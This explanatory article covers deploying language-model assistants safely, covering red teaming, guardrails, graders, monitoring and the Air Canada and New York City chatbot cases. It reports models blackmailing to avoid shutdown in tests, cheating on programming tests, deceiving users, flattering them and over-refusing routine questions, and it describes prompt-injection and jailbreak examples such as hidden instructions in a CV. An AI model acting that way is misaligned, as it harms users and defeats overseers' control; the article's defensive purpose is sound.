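# Deploying language models safely to the public, and whether their known flaws can be fixed in the model

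## How a language model becomes a product, and where its flaws can be corrected

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it produces a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around such models, and many other companies pay for access to the same models to answer customers, write software or search their own files.

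Known flaws of language models include stating falsehoods confidently, flattering users, and sometimes following instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. A company can try to correct such flaws in the model itself or in the product built around it. A *model-level fix* changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, through further training or a new design. A *product-level measure* is a check, limit or procedure added around the model without changing the weights.

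### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists. The model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next in a text, and the software around it draws one, usually one of the likelier ones. The software adds that token to the text, and the calculation repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

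Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, *pretraining*, they run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

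Training a model to predict the next word rewards knowledge and reasoning wherever they help it guess correctly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of 347 × 28, where a model needs some version of the procedure for multiplying to predict the worked solution. This training doesn't directly reward truth, because the text has no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. It also doesn't teach the model about anything more recent than the training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with training data that stopped in September 2024.

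Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents and isn't yet a good assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early workaround that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, making a helpful reply the most likely continuation. *Post-training* builds the tendency to reply helpfully into the model's weights. Developers first train the model on example answers. People then rate the model's own answers, and an algorithm makes the kind they rated highly more likely.

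Post-training only makes the desired responses more probable. It shifts probabilities across an enormous range of possible texts, using the examples that developers thought to include. By contrast, ordinary code written to refuse refunds after 30 days will refuse on day 31 every time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's released models fall short of the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. Real use contains more unusual cases than any training can cover. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or produce the right outputs for reasons that lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

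Retraining a model to correct one behaviour may change others, even in unrelated contexts. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks, and the model then expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Developers therefore have to test for side effects after retraining, because nobody can yet identify them by inspecting the model's weights.

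### One message through a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop for outdoor gear runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that a pair of boots split after five weeks and asks for a refund. The shop sends text over the internet to a model that an outside developer trained, and gets text back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The shop's assistant is a system in this sense.

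The shop's software puts a *system prompt* before the customer's message, with standing instructions to discuss only orders and products, be polite, and promise no refund outside the returns policy. The shop can rewrite these instructions in minutes, but it may write them badly or include a password, which customers can sometimes coax out of the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises builders to assume that a prompt can leak. How reliably the model follows the prompt depends mostly on the model's developer. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to give priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to the instructions of the company that builds the product, and then to the user's.

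The next step is *retrieval*. The current returns policy is probably not in the weights, so the software searches the shop's files and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. The search may turn up last year's policy, an internal note that the customer has no right to see, or text that an outsider planted, perhaps in a product review. The shop is responsible for correcting these problems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend enforcing access rights before the search instead of after it, and keeping every passage labeled with its source.

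An input check then inspects the input before it reaches the model. This check is a *guardrail*, a rule or classifier (often a smaller model) that can block or reroute a request. It can miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. It can also produce a *false positive* by blocking a harmless request, such as a message from a customer who writes that the boots are killing her. The shop or the guardrail's vendor decides how strict it is, and a stricter setting usually means more false positives.

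The model then receives everything as one long text and generates a reply. Even when that text includes the right policy, the reply may contain an exception that does not exist. The shop has the least control at this stage. It can reword the prompt or switch to another model, but with a proprietary model only the developer holds the weights. Barolo contrasts proprietary models with open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and, with the skill and hardware, retrain. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but this does not guarantee a safer one. According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, even well-meant training for a specialised field can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The assistant's behaviour can also change when the developer updates the model, even if the shop has not changed its own code.

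To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "refund order 4417, €140". The shop's software, not the model, carries out the request. Before it does, ordinary code can check whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the refund falls within the policy, and whether the sum is small enough to pay without a human's approval. If the shop skips these checks, the model in effect controls its refunds.

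An output check scans the draft reply before the customer sees it. It catches credit card numbers well but false statements much less reliably, because a false statement about refunds looks like a true one unless the check compares it with the refund policy. Another model can make that comparison, but it also makes mistakes.

Finally, the software writes a *log*. Suppose the assistant told the customer that she had 60 days to return the boots, when the policy says 30. If the shop kept only the chat, it can't tell why. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend also recording the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the decisions of each check, with limits on how long personal data is kept, so that the shop can trace the cause. If retrieval supplied an outdated page, the shop can fix the error by deleting the page. If retrieval supplied the right page and the model departed from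 it, the shop can add a check or replace the free-form answer with a link to the policy. The developer is responsible for making the model itself less likely to depart from the page.

### The five flaws

The cases in the following sections turn on five flaws.

- A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact, such as a court ruling that never happened. Retrieval makes it less frequent without ruling it out.
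- *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests, as when a model praises a haiku and passes over its wrong syllable count. It comes partly from post-training, because the people who rate answers don't always rate the most accurate one highest.
- A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to break its own rules. Sometimes it is enough to rephrase a refused request or to split it into innocent-looking steps.
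- *Prompt injection* is text in a web page, email or file that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction; David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of hidden text in a CV that tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The attacker need not have any access to the system, and the person using it is often the victim.
- An *agent*, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, exceeds its permissions when it does something that its user or operator did not authorise, such as deleting files that it only had to read. The cause may be an injected instruction or a plain error, and access wider than the task needs makes both more costly.

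Hallucination and sycophancy can occur without an attacker, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injection by definition involve text that gets around the rules or the user's wishes, usually written for that purpose. This difference matters a good deal when deciding whether a flaw has been fixed.

### What "fixed" can mean

In the strictest sense a flaw is fixed when it *cannot occur*. Conventional software sometimes gets there. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that, as David C explains, the database never interprets the input as an instruction. No training method gives a comparable guarantee about what a language model will write. A product can still rule out particular consequences. If the shop's assistant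 has no refund tool, it cannot pay a refund, whatever it writes. (It can still promise one.)

A weaker claim is that the flaw occurs rarely in ordinary use. Testers estimate this by running typical requests and counting failures. Whether the failure rate is low enough depends on the number of requests and how much harm a failure does. An assistant that handles 50,000 messages a month and answers one in a thousand falsely gives 50 false answers a month. That may be tolerable when the questions are about boot sizes, but not when they are about drug doses.

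The claim that the flaw *stays rare when someone tries to cause it* is harder to support. A test on typical requests is weak evidence for it, because an attacker looks for unusual ones and can try again after each failure. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work, which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a single attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success is probably higher.

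Developers respond with *adversarial training*, in which they collect attacks that worked and train the model to handle them properly. The method needs examples of each weakness, and people keep finding new ones. One public effort cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The report also compiles developers' own figures for prompt injection on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate within ten attempts fell over that period but remained relatively high.

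### Whether better models will be enough

Some researchers expect the flaws to fade as training improves. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making models behave as intended) at Anthropic, set out evidence for this from 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Several models from early that year cheated on programming tests or deceived users. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misconduct from another and a third judges the transcript. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too.

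Ordinary post-training reduced one serious flaw, agentic misalignment, from common to hard to find, at least in the situations that the testers set up. This flaw includes cases where a model acting as an agent resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples and reward data aimed at it, and the rate in its tests fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there in later models. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and some models show signs of recognising a test, though Anthropic judged this a minor factor in its own results. Leike also warns that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model produces.

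David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has, because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. On this view, training that lowers the success rate of attacks is welcome, but builders should design their systems as though some attack will succeed. For instance, when the model reads text from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

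The argument is strong for prompt injection, where an attacker needs only one opening and ordinary code can block the harmful action. It is weaker for hallucination and sycophancy. No permission setting stops a false medical answer or a flattering one, because the harm is in the words. The product-level measures against harmful text are mostly classifiers and other models, which also make errors. For these flaws, training the model better may matter more than adding safeguards around it.

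Containment also has drawbacks. An agent without access to email cannot send one for its user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human review is often impractical in a chat service with millions of users. A company under pressure to make its agent more useful will be tempted to loosen the limits as the measured failure rate falls. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the company measured failures in ordinary use or when people were deliberately trying to cause them.

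## How product teams test and monitor: Microsoft's red teaming of over 100 products

*Red teaming* means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its failures. Microsoft has had a team that does this for AI since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The operations covered over 100 products, some of them models and others systems such as copilots and plugins.

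### How Microsoft's team works

Microsoft's red team starts with the harm a product could do and works backward to how it might happen. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it, since a model that helps with short stories poses much less risk than the same model summarising patients' records. The team then decides whom to imitate, which may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into harmful output by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the accidental case is probably worse. The team reports its findings to the product's engineers, who design the fix.

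One operation examined an AI video-processing application that relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted file to gain access to the company's internal resources. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The flaw was in FFmpeg, so retraining the AI model would not have fixed it.

In another operation the team tested how a chatbot answers people in distress. Testers held long conversations in the role of a user who had lost a loved one, for example, or one who spoke of self-harm. Here the weakness lay in the model's training, and the testers needed outside help even to recognise it. They were working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate acceptable replies from risky ones. (OpenAI later had clinicians grade ChatGPT's replies in such conversations.)

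The study draws eight lessons:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text, for instance, needs no tests for attacks hidden in such text.
2. Simple attacks are often enough. Researchers can calculate an attack from a model's weights, but requests written by hand often work as well.
3. Red teaming is different from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can come across new ones.
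4. Automation widens the search. The team's open-source tool, PyRIT, writes variations of a request, sends them and scores the answers. Repeated runs also show how often a failure occurs.
5. People remain essential. A model used as a grader recognises hate speech well enough but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, and only a person can say whether a reply is unsettling to read.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure. To check an image generator for gender bias, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand.
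7. Language models make old security problems worse and add new ones. Builders should assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input.
8. The work of securing these systems will never be complete.

The last lesson is the most relevant to whether flaws can be fixed in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Training can make that prompt harder to find. The practical aim is to make attacks unprofitable through repeated rounds of attack and repair, like those Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. The team expects layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory bug that was common in software in the early 2000s.

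This is Microsoft's account of its own work, and Microsoft does not report how many failures the team found or how many of the fixes lasted. The account is good evidence that certain kinds of failure exist, but weak evidence of how common they are. It covers work only through 2024, and developers have since begun training models to attack the developers' own browser agents.

### Teams without a red team

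Most companies that build on language models have no red team like Microsoft's. In an early study, *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), Parnin and colleagues interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products. The engineers' usual testing methods worked badly because the same test could pass on one run and fail on the next.

Later studies suggest that testing still depends mostly on people reading answers. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in early 2025 who worked on products such as a healthcare speech system, a legal research tool and a voice interface for cars. Four were software engineers, and the others were researchers, designers, data scientists and marketing staff. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, which meant trying the system and forming an impression. Seventeen collected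 user feedback, fifteen worked with subject experts, and only three used another model as a grader. The paper also summarises a survey of Microsoft's product teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which only about 36% had proper ways to evaluate their systems.

The most common difficulty, which affected 17 of the 19, was reliably turning a test result into an improvement. One team learned from a tester that its chatbot sounded patronising, but could not tell from this whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Another participant asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 on groundedness, a measure of how far the retrieved documents support its answers. The engineers proposed to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

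This difficulty matters because a company has to know whether the model or something around it caused a failure before choosing which to change. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams write down in advance each component's most likely failure, how they would notice it and what they could then adjust. They also recommend changing one thing at a time.

Most teams don't have both options. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users. Fourteen used the developer's models without further training. Several said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it for each new version. They made their agents reliable by restricting them, for example by letting them read data but not change it, or take only a few steps before a person had to step in.

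Some of the missing skills have little to do with programming. Engineers know how to test code that has one right answer, but many had no method for reading a few hundred replies and sorting them into categories that colleagues would agree on, and they dismissed their own attempts as unscientific. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that human-computer interaction research has such methods. They work in that field, but the interviews support their claim. Experts in law or medicine were expensive to hire, and internal testers found the work boring. One participant described the job as "95% communication" because designers, engineers and product managers each meant something different by quality. Only six of the 19 described keeping records of their methods for later projects.

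### From a list of harms to a release

The team behind the outdoor shop's support assistant, for example, would first list what could go wrong. The assistant might invent an exception to the returns policy, show one customer another's order, or refund the wrong person.

Public lists help with this step. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary Generative AI Profile that describes twelve risks. NIST advises organisations to assign responsibility for these risks, test before release, monitor afterwards, and plan for incidents, including how to switch the system off. The security foundation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and a separate one for agents. It advises builders to treat a model's output as untrusted, give its tools only the permissions the task needs, and require a person's approval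 for consequential actions. The lists can't show which harm would hurt the shop's customers most, but the staff who handle returns probably know.

The next step is to build a *test set*, a collection of inputs with a description of what a good answer contains. Pan and colleagues found that teams in several industries begin with a small set of questions and approved answers, collect real interactions, and add to the set as experts review them. The shop would take messages from its own support inbox, remove names and order numbers, and keep the misspelled and angry ones. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labeling data. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no such set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

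The team then writes grading criteria, which tend to change once people start using them. Suppose one criterion is that a reply must state the returns policy correctly. The first reply does so, but only after three paragraphs about boot care. The second correctly quotes the 30-day limit, but the customer's boots were faulty, and faulty goods fall under a different rule. Nobody had thought of either problem before reading the replies. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria partly by grading. After changing a criterion, graders have to regrade the earlier replies, because otherwise a better score may come from the new criterion and not from a better assistant.

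People cannot read thousands of replies after every change, so teams use a model for much of the grading and need to know how well it grades. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. One researcher had labeled 48 of the responses as harmful, following criteria written after a trial round of labeling. Depending on the grader, the attack success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two graders disagreed about which model was easier to attack.

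Simple agreement with human labels can hide a poor grader when harmful answers are rare. One of the eight, OpenAI's moderation classifier, missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 45 that the researcher considered harmless. It still agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. A grader that called everything harmless would have scored 95%. For this reason Wan and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

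κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The moderation classifier scored 0.21, and the best grader, a model prompted with explicit criteria, scored 0.81. Some of the disagreement came from different views of what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd news story is misinformation. Graders also made mistakes. For example, the moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

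Human labels also contain mistakes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of judging whether a business agent had completed its task. The model grader alone was right in 75.6% of cases, human reviewers alone in 67.9%, and the two together in 82.1%. The paper did not test whether chance could explain these differences. A model grader may also rate the same text differently each time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research in which graders of open-ended text were so inconsistent that, in the worst cases, their ratings were almost arbitrary. A careful team therefore checks its grader against labels that several people have reviewed, and runs it more than once. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had experts check the answers that the grader rated with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

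Once the test set and grader are ready, the team reruns them after every change to the prompt or the model. These *regression tests* check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. They are necessary even when the new model is better overall, because prompts and checks come to depend on how the old one behaved. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept an old model running alongside its replacement for this reason. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also advises repeating red teaming when an application's structure changes, and measuring the attack success rate over several runs because it varies between sessions.

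Small test sets miss many problems. If the shop's assistant answers 2% of messages wrongly and a new prompt doubles that rate, 200 test conversations would show about 4 failures before the change and 8 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 conversations, the team would expect 40 and 80, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A perfect score doesn't rule out failures either, since an assistant that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row.

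The release itself can be gradual. Many teams in Pan and colleagues' study started with their own employees, where errors do less damage and experts are close by. The shop could then open the assistant to a small share of customers and compare complaints before going further. The team should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because a deadline makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that when problems came up late in development, everyone agreed to go live and deal with them later, and then nobody paid for the repair. OpenAI's release tests also failed to stop the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

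### How many of a guardrail's alarms are right

Suppose that an assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a guardrail catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It catches 950 harmful messages and misses 50, but it also flags 9,990 harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all messages correctly, but fewer than 9% of its 10,940 flags are right because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

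A second, slower check can examine only the flagged messages, about 1% of the total. Suppose it confirms 98% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. That removes most of the false alarms, but it cannot recover the 50 harmful messages the first check missed, and it wrongly clears 19 more. The second check can help more if the team also makes the first one stricter. In the last row of the table, the first check catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

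| Arrangement | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| The same check, then a second | 931 | 69 | 500 | 65% |
| A stricter first check, then the second | 970 | 30 | 1,499 | 39% |

With the stricter first check, the pair misses fewer harmful messages than the single check and raises far fewer false alarms. However, about 31,000 messages are briefly delayed while a second model checks them, which adds to the running cost. The calculation probably overstates the second check's accuracy, because that check receives only messages the first one flagged, and two similar models often make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless messages it receives instead of 5%, the share of correct flags in the second row falls from 65% to 32%.

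An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on five collections of answers, and the models wrongly flagged between about 4% and 59% of the safe answers. Some answers were chosen to be difficult, and an answer counted as flagged if a model objected at any point in it, so the rates are likely to be lower in ordinary use. Even at 4%, the single check would raise about 40,000 false alarms per million messages, and only one flag in 43 would be right.

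A guardrail on answers also has to act before the user reads them, but most chatbots show their text as they write it. Yu and colleagues built a system that holds back each sentence until a guard model has checked it, while the chatbot writes the next one. The system caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

### Customer-service bots that act for strangers

A bot can do harm even when no message would trigger a guardrail. At the DEF CON 34 security conference in Las Vegas in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti presented flaws in AI customer-service agents. Companies had paid for the reports through *bug bounties*, which are rewards for outsiders who find and disclose flaws. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in a few weekends without using an automated scanner, according to *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026).

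Many customer service bots can email customers a transcript of their chat. Some did not properly check who was asking, so a stranger could have a fraudulent message sent to someone else from the company's real support address. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also describes ways to bypass the two-factor checks meant to confirm a customer's identity.

Better training would not reliably prevent this, because a model that follows its instructions perfectly can still act for the wrong person. Ordinary code can verify the customer before the bot acts. Heaton advises companies to list everything their bot can do, and to add a second check, ideally by a human, to any action that moves money or data. The bounties show that several companies had missed such a check, but they can't be used to estimate how many bots have the same flaw, because bounty hunters look for weak targets.

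Assistants inside companies have a similar problem. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Beede at the same conference, reports a month-long test of two assistants that employees used through the chat program Slack. The assistants carried out requests with the broad permissions of a service account instead of those of the employee who asked, so an employee could get them to do things the company's systems would not have let that employee do directly.

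The model's own weakness mattered more in a demonstration that the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso gave in Prague. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that a comics shop's bot refused a plain request for programming help but wrote the code when Alonso attached the request to a question about comics. Outsiders could use the bot as a free AI service because the shop pays for every answer. Limiting each visitor's use would keep the bill down but wouldn't make the model any better at staying on the subject.

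### Watching the system after release

Some failures will get past both the tests and the guardrails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that operators should expect these failures and monitor the whole system, as security teams monitor a company's computers for intruders. Ordinary software often shows an error when it breaks, but an assistant that has obeyed a planted instruction may go on writing fluent, polite replies.

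Zhang and colleagues list fourteen kinds of threat and the records that could reveal each one. For the shop's assistant, those records would include the source of each retrieved document and whether its text had changed, the number of tool calls per message, and any change to what the assistant stores between conversations. They also suggest tracking a safety score over a whole conversation, because a guardrail that checks one message at a time would miss a request that an attacker has spread over several innocent-looking messages.

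Records are useful only if someone acts on them. The shop might set an alert to go off if hourly refunds reach twice their usual number. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to turn off the refund tool or restore last week's prompt without waiting for a meeting. Afterwards, the team traces the cause in the logs, contacts the affected customers and adds the case to the test set.

Zhang and colleagues are right that testing and guardrails are not enough, since even the best arrangement in the example above missed 30 harmful messages in a million. Their claim that the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment is the lack of monitoring, rather than the limits of the models, is harder to accept. Monitoring often detects harm only after it has happened, and nobody can recall a fraudulent email. An identity check would have prevented the transcript flaw with little effort. Alerts also have the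 same problem with rare attacks as guardrails do, so a team that watches dozens of signals will spend most of its time on false alarms. Monitoring seems most valuable for slow or unfamiliar attacks, which nobody knew to test for.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy somewhat. A full record of messages, retrieved documents and tool results is the most useful for an investigation, but it is also a second copy of everything customers told the assistant, and an attacker may steal it. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. False alarms reduce privacy further. If employees review every flag from the single check above, they read 9,990 harmless messages to find 950 harmful ones, and a message that sets off a safety filter may well be about someone's health or a violent partner. The second automated check would reduce the harmless messages they read to about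 500.

Operators can also store less. For retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a hash, a short fingerprint that shows whether a text has changed without containing it. This does not work for conversations, since an investigator has to read what the customer and the assistant wrote. The shop could remove names, let only a few employees open the logs and delete full chats after 30 days, but the deletion would prevent it from tracing an attack that began two months earlier.

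## Air Canada's chatbot and the company's duty for invented answers

In February 2024, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had relied on a false answer from the chatbot on its website. The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, involved less than a thousand dollars, but lawyers still cite it when they discuss who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

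### A refund that the policy did not allow

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on those fares, which excluded requests made after travel.

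Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and, five days later, a ticket back, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the link led to the correct policy. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website. He also found that the link did not excuse the airline, because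 customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant text.

The legal ground was *negligent misrepresentation*. A business commits it when it owes a customer a duty of care and fails to take reasonable care that its information is accurate, and the customer reasonably relies on that information and loses money. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares itemised in the ruling actually give damages of $670.88, because two of the tribunal's additions are wrong by $10 each.)

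The ruling does not establish what technology the chatbot used. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have typed it into a script. Rivers's reasoning applies in both cases, but a scripted error would not be a hallucination, and the airline could fix it by editing a sentence.

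### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot did run on a language model, through Microsoft's cloud service. The city launched it in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions with information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it was advising businesses to break the law. It wrote that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

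At a panel in March 2024, New York City's commissioner for small businesses brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." The city kept its own chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot. A new notice warned visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

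The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), by 2025 the chatbot was refusing questions it should have answered, including some about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could help with a summer camp for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

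The auditors and the city also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy, which the city put above 95%. The auditors divided by all the questions asked, instead of only those with a recorded answer, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but about 2% of all questions, and each side preferred the figure that supported its case. Neither share measures accuracy, because most users leave no rating and a shopkeeper who has received false legal advice may not know it is false.

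In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The repairs the city had described (warnings, updated source material and a narrower scope) were all product-level measures.

### One fare question through a chain of checks

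A company that uses another developer's model can do much more than post a warning. Suppose an airline's assistant runs on a language model, and the airline has the same bereavement policy as Air Canada. A customer writes that her grandmother has died, that she is flying tomorrow, and that she would like to know whether she can apply for the reduced fare after the trip. The airline could handle her question in six steps:

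1. A scope check decides whether the assistant should answer at all. A question about fares goes through, while a question about visas gets a refusal and a link.
2. Retrieval software turns the question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar numbers. It puts the best matches into the prompt, ideally including the bereavement page.
3. The model drafts an answer from those passages and quotes the sentence it relied on. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted words really appear on the page.
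4. A claim checker, usually a second model, splits the draft into single statements and compares each with the passages. Suppose the draft states that the airline offers bereavement fares, that customers can apply after travelling, and that they have 90 days. The bereavement page supports the first statement, contradicts the second and does not mention the third, so the software blocks the draft.
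5. For prices, deadlines and legal terms, the product shows fixed text that the airline's staff have written and approved. The model chooses the paragraph but cannot change its wording.
6. If a check fails or the customer disputes the answer, the software passes the conversation to an employee, along with the passages it found.

The answer can still be wrong, because the search may fetch the wrong page. The phrase "apply after the trip" resembles the wording of the general refund page, which might well allow 90 days. The model then quotes that page correctly, and the claim checker approves every statement because it only compares the answer with the page. The same thing happens if the search finds an old version of the bereavement policy that allowed late requests. The airline can reduce this risk by making one employee responsible for each policy and deleting old versions.

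The model may also misread the right page, for instance by overlooking the exception for completed travel. The claim checker is most likely to catch this kind of error, unless the policy is unclear, because no automatic check can settle what the airline meant. For example, Moffatt applied the day before the flight home, when the travel was arguably not yet complete, but the ruling does not discuss this point.

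Fixed text fails if the model picks the wrong paragraph or nobody updates it. Employees make mistakes too. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the death, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way. The evidence doesn't show that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel.

### How far retrieval helps

Without retrieval, a model must answer from what its weights retain, and its training encourages it to guess when that is not enough. Sellers of legal research tools once presented retrieval as a near-complete fix for this problem. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

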